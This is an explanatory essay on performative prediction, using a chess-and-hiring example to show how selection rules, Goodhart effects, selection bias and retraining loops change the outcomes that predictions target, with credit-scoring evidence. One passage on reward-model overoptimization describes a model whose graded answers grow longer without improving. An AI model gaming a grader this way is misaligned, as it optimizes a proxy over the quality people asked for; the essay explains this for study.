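# Performative prediction: how using a correlation to select people changes the outcome it predicted

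## What it means for a prediction to change its outcome

Performative prediction is prediction whose use changes the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Economists and sociologists have written about such effects since the 1920s. Researchers in machine learning, the field that builds predictive models from past data, took them up in 2020 and gave them their present name. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the word "performative" to the philosophy of language, where a sentence such as "I apologize" is performative because the speaker apologizes by saying it.

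Suppose an employer looks through ten years of personnel records and finds that staff who play chess well have also done better in the job. Nobody hired them for their chess, and in most cases nobody knew about it. The managers start to prefer strong chess players when hiring, and give them the better training places because they expect more from them. A few years later, the chess players might still be ahead, but part of their lead now comes from the better training. Or applicants might hear about the preference, and those who never cared for chess might spend a summer memorizing openings, so that a chess rating no longer predicts much about how well someone will do the job. In both cases, the old records date from a time when chess had no effect on hiring or training, and the managers changed that by acting on the correlation.

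In this story, the chess rating is a *feature*, a measured fact about a person that a model uses to predict. Later job performance is the *outcome*, what the managers want to predict. The model's prediction for a person is their *score*, and the *selection rule* turns scores into decisions about who gets a job, a loan or a training place.

Analysts usually build such a model by *supervised learning*: they fit it to past pairs of features and outcomes so that its average error on them is small. If x is a person's features, y the outcome and f(x) the score, a common choice is the f that minimizes the average of (y − f(x))². A small error on old records is a reason to expect a small error on new applicants only if both come from the same *distribution*, that is, if each combination of features and outcomes is as common among the new people as among the old. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in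 *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, point out that the standard theory assumes this by treating the process that generates the data as something no model can affect. The assumption fails for the chess employer once the employer uses chess to decide who gets trained.

A model's prediction about people does not always influence events, although *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the research, describes every such prediction as performative. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) distinguishes *private* predictions, which have no influence on events, from *public* ones, which can alter them. A score that an analyst computes and files away is private, even though it concerns a person. The word "public" is a little misleading for selection rules, because an employer can keep every score secret from the applicants and still change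 their careers by acting on the scores.

### Predictions that fulfil or defeat themselves

A prediction can make the outcome it predicts more or less likely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that when a video platform predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. That prediction is self-fulfilling. When a traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to it and the road fills up, so the prediction is self-defeating.

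In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) explains whether a prediction fulfils or defeats itself by how people respond to what they expect of others. "Trackers" do what they expect most others to do, like depositors who join a run on a bank, and a population of them makes predictions come true. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect from others, like drivers who avoid the road they think everybody else will take, and they make predictions fail. A selection rule can change the outcome it predicted without either sort of person. The chess players need not know that anyone scored them, because the managers change the outcome themselves when they hand out the training places.

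People sometimes make a prediction in the hope of preventing the outcome it predicts. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe US school districts that predict each student's chance of graduating and then give extra help to those whose chance is low. If the help works, students the model marked as likely to drop out will graduate, and the model will look inaccurate because the schools used it well.

The term "self-fulfilling prophecy" comes from the sociologist Robert Merton, who defined it in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) as a false picture of a situation that leads people to act in a way that makes the picture true. In his parable, set in 1932, a rumour spreads that a sound bank is insolvent, depositors queue to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals ruin the bank. He contrasted this with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet does not alter its orbit.

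Merton was mainly interested in racial discrimination, and one of his examples is a selection rule. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions, arguing that Black workers broke strikes. After the First World War, thousands of Black workers who were out of work and shut out of the unions and many jobs took work from employers whose staff were on strike. The unionists could then point to the strikebreaking as proof of their claim. Merton argued that the exclusion had caused the strikebreaking, rather than the reverse, and cited as evidence that Black workers had almost stopped breaking strikes in industries whose unions had since admitted them. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because much else in American industry changed over the same decades.

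Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, narrowed the definition with two conditions. The belief must lead to conduct that makes it true, so that a different belief would have produced a different outcome. At least some of the people involved must also wrongly think that the belief merely reflected the facts. For example, a teacher who thinks a student is gifted teaches that student better, the student does well, and both conclude that the student was gifted all along. Driving on the left in Britain does not qualify, because every driver knows that people do it only because others do. Biggs also doubts whether all of Merton's examples qualify. If white Americans denied Black children decent schools out of hatred and fear, and the belief that those children were inferior was only an excuse, then correcting the belief would have changed little.

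Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy required the belief to be false at the start, and Biggs relaxed this to "false or arbitrary". Performative prediction has no such requirement, and in the chess example the correlation was real before anyone used it to hire people.

### Whether a published forecast can come true

The economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of economic theory and statistics alone. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's account of his reasoning, any forecast with enough authority and reach causes economic activity that affects the outcome, and so invalidates itself. For example, if a trusted institute forecasts a high copper price for the spring, producers raise output now, and the spring price ends up lower than forecast.

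A forecast can change an outcome and still predict it correctly. Grunberg and Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about election forecasts, made this point in 1954. Let p be the forecast and R(p) the outcome that follows if the forecaster publishes p, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The public forecast is correct if R(p) = p.

To see that one exists, draw a square with the forecast along the bottom edge and the outcome up the side, and add the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, where forecast and outcome are equal. The curve of R starts on the left edge, so it starts on or above the diagonal. It ends on the right edge, so it ends on or below the diagonal. If R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, you can draw the curve without lifting the pencil, and then it has to meet the diagonal somewhere. The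 forecast at that point comes true after publication. (In algebra: R(p) − p is at least 0 when p = 0 and at most 0 when p = 1, so it equals 0 somewhere in between. For several quantities at once, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem does the same work.)

Suppose a forecast says a road will be filled to a fraction p of its capacity, and drivers respond by filling it to 1 − p. A forecast of 0.2 leads them to fill it to 0.8, and a forecast of 0.9 leads them to fill it to 0.1, so both forecasts cause their own errors, much as Morgenstern feared. A forecast of 0.5 is correct, because drivers respond to it by filling the road to 0.5.

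This result has limits. Suppose instead that all the drivers take the road whenever the forecast is below 0.5 and all avoid it otherwise. The curve then jumps across the diagonal, and no forecast is right. Even where a correct forecast exists, the proof does not give its value. Palacio-Vera objects that the forecaster would have to know R to calculate it, including how far people will believe the forecast, and that each degree of belief gives a different answer. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a more general model of markets under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

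*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) removed both the continuity condition and the need to know R, but it used a weaker notion of correctness. It considers predictions that change outcomes but not features. The forecaster may choose forecasts partly at random, and they need only match outcomes on average, both overall and on a list of further checks, such as one for each group of people. An algorithm can then find suitable forecasts by publishing predictions and recording the outcomes, however abruptly people respond. Its error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations. On the road with the jump, a forecaster could publish 0.49 on a random half of the days and 0.50 on the others. The road would be full on half the days and empty on the rest, so the average forecast would be 0.495 and the average outcome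 0.5.

Forecasts can be correct in this sense and still be of little use. Perdomo proves that they can pass every such check while explaining none of the variation in outcomes. For example, suppose an employer's treatment of recruits affects them so strongly that a recruit with score p succeeds with probability exactly p. If everybody gets a score of 0.5, half of them succeed, and the scores are right on average in every group. But the scores don't distinguish between recruits, and their average squared error, 0.25, is the largest that any scoring could produce at this company. Everybody would have succeeded if scored 1 and failed if scored 0, so giving everybody either score would have predicted every outcome correctly.

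### From forecasts to models of people

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021; first released in 2020) brought the idea into machine learning, and the example of the bank that raises a borrower's interest rate comes from it. Let θ be the settings of a model, such as the weight it puts on chess. Supervised learning evaluates every θ on one fixed distribution D. The paper replaces D with D(θ), the distribution of features and outcomes that would arise if the employer deployed the model with settings θ. It calls the function D(·) the *distribution map*. When the weight on chess is zero, D(0) describes the old company, and when the weight is large, D(θ) describes a company where applicants cram openings and strong players get the training. In general the employer does not know the map and sees data only from the models it has deployed.

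The map covers only changes that the model causes. If a recession makes every recruit look worse, the data have shifted, but the shift is not performative.

A model's *performative risk* is its average error on the data that its own deployment produces. If Risk(θ, D) is the average error of model θ on distribution D, and D(θ) is the distribution that results from deploying θ, then the performative risk is Risk(θ, D(θ)). Because θ appears twice, there are two ways to lower the risk, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning and steering. An employer learns when it finds better weights for applicants as they are. It steers when its use of the model makes the data easier to predict, for example by withholding training from people with low scores, who then do as badly as the model predicted. The performative risk alone is not enough to tell which of these has happened.

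In 1954, Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon considered one forecast for a whole market or electorate, whereas a model gives each person a separate score. Using the model can change that person's outcome, features, or both. Kehrenberg and colleagues find both effects at the bank, where the higher interest rate makes default more likely and customers who know about the model change their payment patterns to look safer.

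### Goodhart's law, and what it leaves out

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, remarked that a pattern found in past statistics is likely to collapse when the authorities start to rely on it "for control purposes". The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The psychologist Donald Campbell similarly argued in the same decade that the more heavily people rely on a number for social decisions, the stronger the pressures to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. School achievement tests were one of his examples.

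Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in *Goodhart Taxonomy* that the law lumps together at least four mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, worked them out in more detail:

- *Regressional*: an imperfect measure contains noise, and whoever picks the highest values picks noise along with quality. The best chess players among the applicants will usually stand out less as employees than as players.
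- *Extremal*: the usual relation may not hold at extreme values. Height helps in basketball, but MIRI's *New paper* (2018) gives the case of Robert Wadlow, at 2.72 metres the tallest person on record, who needed leg braces to walk.
- *Causal*: someone intervenes on the measure, or on something connected with it, and thereby breaks its link with the goal.
- *Adversarial*: other people with aims of their own exploit the measure, like the applicants who memorize openings.

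Causal Goodhart is the type closest to the chess problem. Suppose that a taste for hard problems produces both chess skill and good work, and that chess itself contributes nothing. An employer that gives its staff chess lessons will improve their chess but not their work. An employer that selects people who learned chess for their own reasons avoids this, because their chess skill still reflects a taste for hard problems. Manheim and Garrabrant insist that causal Goodhart requires an intervention, although selection on a misunderstood measure can worsen the regressional and extremal effects.

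*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses the term more loosely. Its example is a reward model, a model that grades another model's answers. Because informative answers tend to be both long and good, the reward model may learn to grade by length, and selecting answers by its grades then yields longer answers that are no better. On Manheim and Garrabrant's stricter account, picking the longer answers from an existing pool should still yield more informative ones on average. The failure occurs only if some process lengthens answers without adding information.

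Performativity covers more cases than Goodhart's law. Kehrenberg and colleagues stress that it doesn't require anyone to manipulate anything. Drivers who follow their navigation system from a concert onto a small country road can jam it when they only want to get home. The correlation can also grow stronger, a case that Manheim and Garrabrant exclude by defining a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the statistical relation between measure and goal. This happens at the chess employer if strong players get the better training and applicants don't try to improve their chess. The players' lead over their colleagues widens, and a manager who watches only for the collapse that Goodhart described will see nothing wrong. Perdomo notes that someone who looks only at the resulting data might well conclude that the predictor was simply very good and had no influence on the data.

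## Finding out why a feature predicts the outcome

The chess employer has ten years of records in which the better chess players did better work, but doesn't know why. Ability might make people good at both chess and the job, or chess might teach something useful in the job. The effect of selecting on chess depends on the explanation, which the employer cannot find through supervised learning, however many records it has.

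### Four worlds with identical records

Let C be a person's chess skill and Y their job performance, both measured in standard deviations from the mean. Suppose both are normally distributed and their correlation is 0.3. People with C = 1 play chess better than about 84% of people, and their job performance averages 0.3 standard deviations above the mean.

Each of the following worlds produces these records. "Noise" stands for everything else that affects a quantity, and it varies independently from person to person.

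1. *Common cause.* Ability, A, which also has average 0 and standard deviation 1, helps people at chess and at work: C = 0.5A + noise and Y = 0.6A + noise. The correlation between chess and performance is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, although chess does nothing for performance.
2. *Chess causes performance.* Y = 0.3C + noise. Perhaps chess teaches people to check a plan before they act on it.
3. *Performance leads people to chess.* C = 0.3Y + noise. Perhaps staff who work well finish on time and join the company chess club.
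4. *An earlier rule.* Managers long ago began to give chess players better training, and nobody in the head office remembers it. If T is the amount of training, then T = 0.5C + noise and Y = 0.6T + noise, and the correlation is again 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The employer believes that the records date from before anyone used chess, and is mistaken.

In worlds 1 and 3 chess is a *proxy*, a feature that predicts the outcome without causing it.

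Fitting a straight line, Y = bC, by least squares means choosing the b that gives the smallest average squared error. That b is the average of C × Y divided by the average of C², which is 0.3 / 1 = 0.3 in all four worlds. The average squared error is also the same in all four, at 0.91. A more sophisticated learning method couldn't tell the worlds apart either. The averages, standard deviations and correlation completely determine a normal distribution of two quantities, and they are the same in all four worlds, so the worlds generate the same pairs of C and Y with the same frequencies. Having ten times as many records would only make the estimate of the slope more precise.

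The worlds come apart when somebody changes something:

| World | Change in Y if one person's chess rises by 1 | Average Y of people with C = 1 after the employer withdraws any training rule based on chess |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Common cause | 0 | 0.3, as before |
| 2. Chess causes performance | +0.3 | 0.3, as before |
| 3. Performance leads people to chess | 0 | 0.3, as before |
| 4. An earlier rule | +0.3 on average | falls from 0.3 to 0 |

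Worlds 2 and 4 differ only in the last column. In both, an employee who takes up chess today can expect to do better, but in world 4 this is because managers respond to the chess playing. If the head office abolished the old training preference, chess would stop predicting anything in that world.

Something much like world 4 has happened in hospitals. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), a critique of decisions based on predictions about individuals, describes an algorithm that learned from hospital records that patients with asthma were less likely than others to need readmission. Hospitals had been sending asthma patients to intensive care more often, and the better care had lowered their risk. A hospital that treated these patients less intensively because their risk was low would have removed the cause of the low risk.

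### What would tell the worlds apart

The most direct test is for the employer to teach chess to a randomly chosen half of the staff and compare the two halves' performance a year or two later. In worlds 1 and 3 the lessons would make no difference. In world 2 the taught half's performance would rise by 0.3 for each unit their chess improved. In world 4 performance would rise just as in world 2, but only if the managers found out about the new ratings and gave the new players extra training. To measure the effect of chess itself, the experimenter therefore has to keep the ratings from the managers.

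A past change of rule can substitute for an experiment. If some branches never favoured chess players, or stopped favouring them in a known year, there should be no correlation there in world 4 and the usual one in the other worlds. This evidence is easier to gather than an experiment's but weaker, because a company that reorganizes its training often changes its managers and pay at the same time.

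Dates can help rule out world 3. If recruits earned their ratings at school, their later job performance cannot have produced those ratings. But dates don't rule out world 1, because ability comes before both the ratings and the performance.

The employer might also measure ability with a test and fit a model to chess and ability together. In world 1, least squares gives ability a weight of 0.6 and chess a weight of 0. In world 2, if ability is unrelated to chess, chess keeps a weight of 0.3. These results depend on the test measuring ability accurately. If the test results correlate 0.8 with true ability, which would make it a good test, then in world 1 they correlate 0.4 with chess and 0.48 with performance, and chess keeps a weight of (0.3 − 0.4 × 0.48) / (1 − 0.4²), or about 0.13. The employer might well mistake this for a small real effect of chess.

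Extra columns of data can mislead even if they contain no errors. In world 4, training correlates 0.5 with chess and 0.6 with performance, as ability does in world 1, and adding either one to the model reduces the weight on chess to 0. So the employer could have three identical columns of numbers in the two worlds, yet raising somebody's chess skill would improve their work only in world 4. To tell the worlds apart, the employer has to know what the third column means, because people have their ability before they learn chess but get their training because of their chess skill.

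Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Linking a predictive model to causal effect estimation*, worked out when a predictive model gives the effects of its features. Broadly, the features must include every direct cause of the outcome and nothing that the outcome affects. Then, if you change one feature in the model and hold the rest fixed, the score changes by as much as the outcome would if you did the same in the world. The model can be opaque, since the conditions only concern what goes into it. World 3 violates them, because performance affects chess. World 4 satisfies them once training is in the model, which then shows that chess has no effect *if training stays the same*. That doesn't tell an employee whether learning chess would help, because their training would not stay the same if they learned it.

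An employer could hardly list every direct cause of job performance, let alone measure them all, and couldn't tell from correlations alone whether the list was complete. The result is mostly useful as a warning against reading a model's weights as causal effects.

### Whether chess makes people better at other things

Research on chess gives some idea of which world is realistic. World 1 needs a link between cognitive ability and chess skill, which psychologists have measured many times. *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) combined 19 studies with 1,779 participants. Reasoning about new problems, acquired knowledge, short-term memory and processing speed each correlated with chess skill at between 0.22 and 0.25, with an average of 0.24. When the paper grouped abilities by content, the correlation was highest for numerical ability,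 at 0.35, and lowest for visual and spatial ability, at 0.13.

These figures are well below the 0.5 that world 1 assumes, and they may be even lower for the people an employer would consider. The correlation with reasoning was 0.11 in samples of adults, compared with 0.32 in samples of young people, and 0.14 among ranked players, compared with 0.32 among unranked ones. The correlation with full-scale IQ was 0.10, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. However, that average rests on six results, and it rises to 0.24 without one group of elite young players, whose correlation was −0.51.

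Burgoyne and colleagues warn against overinterpreting the differences between groups. All the adults in the studies were ranked players and most of the young people were not, so the effects of age and skill are hard to separate. The ranked players also varied less in rating than chess players in general do, which tends to lower any correlation. If we still take their 0.24 at face value and keep the assumed correlation of 0.6 between ability and performance, ability would produce a correlation between chess and performance of 0.24 × 0.6, or about 0.14. A real employer who found 0.3 should suspect that something else contributed, perhaps patience, a taste for hard problems, or the managers.

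Like the employer's records, a correlation between ability and chess doesn't show which causes the other. The studies could have found the same correlation if practising chess improved people's reasoning, as in a version of world 2. There is experimental evidence on whether it does, though it comes from schools.

The largest trial, evaluated by Jerrim, Macmillan and colleagues (2016) in *Chess in Schools*, involved 4,009 pupils aged nine and ten at 100 schools in England in the school year 2013/14. The chess group had 30 hours of lessons from experienced players during the school day, usually in place of subjects such as music or physical education. A year after the lessons ended, all the children sat the national tests for the end of primary school. Jerrim and colleagues found no evidence that chess had improved results in mathematics, reading or science, either overall or for children from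 poorer families. The teachers were nonetheless very positive about the lessons' effect on pupils' skills, which suggests how a belief in world 2 can survive without an effect.

Sala, Foley and Gobet (2017), in *The Effects of Chess Instruction on Pupils' Cognitive and Academic Skills*, doubt the result. Foley is affiliated with the charity that taught the lessons. They object that a test one year later misses short-term gains, but an employer would have little use for a benefit that disappears within a year. They also object that the mathematics test was too easy to show improvement, since about half the pupils scored above 75%. This objection has some merit, but an easy test would probably shrink an effect without hiding all of it, because the other half of the pupils had plenty of room to improve.

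Earlier studies had looked more promising. *Do the benefits of chess instruction transfer to academic and cognitive skills?* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) combined 24 of them and found that children who learned chess scored about a third of a standard deviation higher than those who did not. But almost none of these studies gave the comparison group another new activity, so the gains might have come from the excitement of doing something different. *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) described two experiments that addressed this by teaching some of the other children checkers or Go. Gobet told Tes, an education magazine, that chess had no effect at all in either experiment. In April 2026 researchers presented *Can Chess Improve Math Skills?*, a trial in 42 classrooms at four US schools, where the lessons explicitly tied chess to topics such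 as geometry and graphs. The overall effects fell just short of statistical significance, and even a clear gain could have come from the math in the lessons rather than the chess.

The evidence is against world 2 as a general account of how chess affects people, but it's weaker against world 2 in a particular job. Thirty hours of chess makes a child a beginner, whereas a strong adult applicant has played for years, and no school test measures how well somebody manages a warehouse. Still, an employer who wanted to improve its staff by teaching them chess would have little evidence that it would work, and would do better to teach them the job.

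### The people missing from the records

In the four worlds, the employer has C and Y for everybody. A real employer knows the performance only of the people it hired. Wang and colleagues find the same gap at HireVue, which sells hiring assessments and trains its models on people its clients already employ, and at the lender Upstart, which can observe defaults only among people who got a loan. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied bail and could see whether defendants committed crimes only if a judge had released them. A judge may have jailed someone for a reason not in the file, so a released defendant with the same file is an unreliable guide to what the jailed one would have done.

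The gap does limited harm if the employer chose people by their chess alone. The staff then differ less in chess than the applicants did, which lowers the correlation, but the slope remains 0.3. The gap does much more harm if the employer also chose by something the model leaves out.

Suppose that past managers interviewed every applicant. Among all applicants, interview marks correlated 0.6 with later performance, chess skill correlated 0.3 with it, and the two were uncorrelated with each other. But the managers gave chess and interview marks equal weight and hired the tenth of applicants with the highest totals. A strong chess player could then get in with a mediocre interview, while a weak one needed a superb interview. As a result, among the people hired, chess skill has a correlation of about −0.71 with interview marks and about −0.12 with performance. An analyst who had only the staff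 records would therefore advise the company against hiring strong chess players.

Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox. *How to hire smarter than the market*, an essay that uses a similar toy model, argues that such a negative correlation is a sign that the employer gave the trait too much weight. The chess example supports this. If the managers had given the interview twice the weight of chess, which is the right ratio given the two correlations, chess and performance would have correlated at about +0.07 among the staff, far below 0.3 but still positive. The analyst can also recover the original weights by including the interview marks in the model, if the managers recorded them and chose staff only on chess and the interview.

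According to a well-known story about Google, people who are good at programming contests are bad at their jobs. The story comes from a recorded talk in which Peter Norvig, the company's director of research, said that winning such a contest was "actually a negative factor for performing well on the job", as quoted by the competitive programmer Arpa. Norvig suggested that contest winners are used to producing answers fast, while the job rewards reflection. But according to *No, programming competitions don't produce bad engineers* (2017), the finding came from a model that a Google team built in the mid-2000s to predict employees' performance, so it covered only people Google had already hired. Contest winners who were otherwise unimpressive may have been hired because of their prizes. Norvig's remark doesn't give the number of employees or the size of the effect, so it can't show whether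 haste or selection was responsible.

An earlier remark by Norvig makes selection a more plausible explanation. In an interview for the book *Coders at Work* (2009), which *Interviewing* (2010) reprints in part, he recalled that one of the best signs of later success at Google was having received the lowest possible mark from one of the interviewers. Peter Seibel, who was interviewing him for the book, pointed out that such people must have done well enough on something else. Somebody at Google presumably saw a strength great enough to outweigh that mark, so the correlation is no reason to look for applicants who interview badly.

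Shafiq (2026), in *Decision Traces*, analysed 10,362 agents at a large US insurance company. Of those with insurance experience on their profile, 28.0% reached a sales target, compared with 33.7% of the others. Shafiq, whose company supplies the insurer's scoring software, concludes that experience is "anti-predictive" and that screening for it would have excluded thousands of productive agents. But all of these agents had already passed the insurer's hiring process. If managers hired inexperienced applicants only when they were outstanding in some other way, experience could predict better performance among applicants and still predict worse performance among the people hired. The data fit both explanations, and only data on how some of the rejected applicants perform could show which is right.

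### When prediction is enough

An employer might reply that it doesn't need to know why chess predicts performance, because it only wants to hire good people and has no plans to teach anybody chess. If it hires the top tenth of applicants by chess rating, their average rating is about 1.75, so their average performance will be about 0.3 × 1.75, or 0.53, above the average for all applicants. This holds in worlds 1, 2 and 3, and in world 4 for as long as the training rule lasts.

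In *Prediction Policy Problems*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) distinguish decisions that depend on what causes an outcome from decisions that only require predicting it. Someone deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether rain dances cause rain, while someone who sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella only needs to know whether it will rain. They argue that economists had concentrated on problems of the first kind and neglected the many of the second.

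They put the difference in a formula. Let X be the decision, Y the outcome and π the payoff, which depends on both. The effect of the decision on the payoff is

dπ/dX = ∂π/∂X + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X).

The first term is the direct effect of the decision on the payoff, with the outcome held fixed. Its size depends on the outcome, since an umbrella is more useful in a downpour, so estimating it requires a prediction of Y. The second term contains ∂Y/∂X, the effect of the decision on the outcome, and estimating that requires knowledge of causes. Carrying an umbrella has no effect on rain, so the second term is zero and an accurate prediction is enough. The weights in the model don't have to correspond to real effects, as long as the model's error is small.

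Kleinberg and colleagues' main example is hip and knee replacement. Patients need months to recover, so the operation is futile for someone who will die soon anyway. The researchers used the records of about 65,000 older Americans who had the surgery in 2010, with 3,305 facts about each, to predict who would die between one and twelve months afterwards. They left out deaths in the first month because the surgery itself might have caused them. They then checked the predictions on about 33,000 other patients. They estimated that, across Medicare, giving other eligible patients the operations that went to the riskiest 10% would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year and redirect $158 million, but would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived.

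Wang and colleagues object that this is nearly four mistaken refusals for each futile operation avoided, and that the calculation assumes all patients with the same risk of death would benefit equally. Kleinberg and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They checked signs of how much a patient stood to gain, such as the number of doctor visits for joint pain, and found that these did not vary significantly with predicted risk. Wang and colleagues accept that their objections are weaker if hospitals use the model only for the very riskiest patients, but they also report that they have never come across a problem where one could find the best intervention without a causal model.

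That seems too sweeping. An employer who has a fixed number of identical jobs and treats all recruits the same comes close to having an umbrella problem. More recent work also suggests that predictions can be very valuable. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) calculated the social return on algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education, and found a "free lunch" in each case. They took this as a reason for more research and careful evaluation, not necessarily for wider use.

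For the chess employer, the argument holds under four conditions. The records must reflect how chess and performance go together among applicants, not only among the people whom past managers picked. Applicants must either not change their chess because of the rule or improve their work along with it, as they would in world 2. Whatever produced the correlation must stay in place, which in world 4 means the old training preference. The employer must not treat recruits differently according to their scores, because the decision would then affect the outcome and the second term of the formula would no longer be zero. If an employer in world 1 gives high scorers better training, world 1 starts to turn into world 4.

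Kleinberg and colleagues' examples of prediction problems include choosing the teachers who will help their pupils most and identifying creditworthy borrowers. Choosing teachers meets the conditions if the school supports all its recruits equally. Identifying borrowers meets them if the bank only decides whether to lend and charges every borrower the same interest rate, but not if it sets each borrower's rate by their score.

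Deciding whom to train is different from deciding whom to hire, even if the employer uses the same score for both. The employer wants to hire people who will perform well, but it wants to train the people whom training will improve most, and a prediction of performance doesn't identify them. Wang and colleagues give the example of a student who is very likely to drop out of school because the family is moving to another city, and whom extra help would hardly keep there. In world 4, a unit of training adds 0.6 to anybody's performance, whether or not they play chess. Managers who reserve training for chess players therefore gain nothing for the company, although their records will show the chess players doing better.

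## How a selection rule turns a proxy into a cause

Suppose the employer is in world 1, where ability makes people good at both chess and the job, and chess itself contributes nothing to job performance. For simplicity, the employer hires every applicant and uses the scores only to allot training, so the records cover every applicant. A person's score is θC, where C is their chess skill and θ is the model's weight on it. Training rises with the score, and recruits with average chess skill get the average amount. Each extra unit of score brings enough extra training to raise performance by 0.5, a number called the *feedback strength*, β.

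The old records give a weight of 0.30, so in the first year a recruit with C = 1 has a score of 0.30. Such recruits would have performed 0.30 above the average anyway, because of their ability, and the training adds 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15. When the employer refits the model to that year's recruits, the slope is 0.45, and chess seems to matter more than it did in the old records. The employer now uses 0.45 as the weight, the training adds 0.225, and the next slope is 0.525. Each year, the new slope is 0.3 + 0.5 × the weight in use.

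| Year | Weight in use | Slope in that year's records | Change in performance if one recruit's chess rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.525 | 0.225 |
| 3 | 0.525 | 0.5625 | 0.2625 |
| Limit | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Each rise is half the one before, and the slope settles where it equals the weight the employer uses, which is when θ = 0.3 + 0.5θ, so θ = 0.3/(1 − 0.5) = 0.60. Half of this slope comes from ability and half from the employer's decisions about training.

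The last column of the table describes a recruit who gets better at chess without becoming more able. Before the rule, this would not have changed their performance. In the limit, it raises their score by 0.60, and the extra training raises their performance by 0.30. Chess skill has become a cause of performance in the ordinary sense that changing it changes performance. If the employer added an accurate measure of ability to the model, chess would now keep a weight of 0.30, whereas before the rule its weight would have dropped to 0.

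Any fair test of the recruits' work would confirm that training improves it. But learning chess leads to that gain only because managers use chess to decide whom to train. If the employer drops the rule, the slope among new recruits returns to 0.30 and the effect of learning chess returns to 0. Employees who were already trained keep their skills, so an analyst who studies existing staff could find a slope near 0.60 for years after the rule ends.

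With a fixed training budget, the company gains nothing overall, but the model looks much better. The correlation between chess and performance rises from 0.30 to 0.53, and the share of the variation in performance that chess accounts for rises from 9% to 28%. The refitted model's average squared error on each year's records stays at 0.91. The correlation rises because the rule makes people's performance more unequal, and the model predicts all of the added inequality.

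*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) analyses this loop for models with any number of features. The average outcome of people with the same features is β times their score plus a *stable signal*, which doesn't depend on the model. Each refit therefore sets their new score to the signal plus β times their previous score. If β is between −1 and 1, the scores settle at the signal divided by 1 − β. In the chess example, the signal is 0.3C. The result still holds if the rule attracts more chess players to apply, but not if weak players cram openings, because a given rating then no longer corresponds to the same ability.

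Hardt also shows that two refits are enough to recover β. The chess slope rose by 0.15 and then by 0.075, so β is 0.075/0.15, or 0.5. In practice, with 1,000 recruits a year, the standard error of the second rise is about 0.04, so a rise of 0.075 might be chance. If the signal or β also changed between the years, for instance because the training got better, the ratio no longer gives β. The method also doesn't show why the slope was 0.30 to begin with, because the employer would see the same sequence of slopes if chess caused performance, as in world 2.

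### Training, jobs and loans

The chess employer changes the outcome by giving people something that helps produce it. A first job, a place at a good school or a cheap loan can have this effect. Recipients may benefit for the rest of their lives, but people who come along after the rule ends get nothing from it.

When a bank charges risky borrowers more interest, it is hard to measure how much a low score itself adds to default, because people with low scores are usually already in worse financial shape. *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores* (Duarte and Fonseca, 2026) compares people whose scores differed for almost no reason. When someone applies for credit, the lender's inquiry can lower their score, but the scoring rule counts several inquiries within 14 days as one. Two people with nearly identical credit reports can therefore have different scores if one made a second application just inside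 the 14 days and the other just outside.

An extra counted inquiry lowered scores by five points on average. This did not make people with clean records default more often, but among people who already had black marks, the default rate rose by 3.2 percentage points over two years. Duarte and Fonseca estimate that at least 13% of the relationship between scores and default in this second group is self-fulfilling.

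The corresponding share in the chess example is 50%. Once the slope has settled, the share that the rule produces equals β, whatever the size of the signal. If we treat the credit market as a settled system, as a rough comparison, β is at least 0.13 for people with black marks and about 0 for people with clean records. Hardt's model allows β to differ between people. An analyst who estimated a single β for all borrowers would understate the effect on the people it harms.

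Public Citizen's *Study finds credit score changes affect default rate* reprints the abstract of a paper with a much larger estimate, by Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Alexander Wirth, who studied an online lending marketplace. A regulatory change in March 2020 gave different credit ratings to borrowers of similar risk, and a score one standard deviation higher reduced default over the following year by 76%. The two results do not directly conflict, since a standard deviation is a far bigger change than five points. But the pandemic also disrupted many borrowers' incomes in March 2020, so the 14-day rule probably gives the cleaner comparison.

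Companies that produce credit scores may have little reason to reduce the feedback. Duarte and Fonseca show that a company would try to limit self-fulfilling defaults if it wanted accurate forecasts, but not if it wanted its scores to separate defaulters from everyone else. The defaults that the scores cause make that separation look better. The chess employer also has little reason to reduce the feedback if it judges its model by the correlation.

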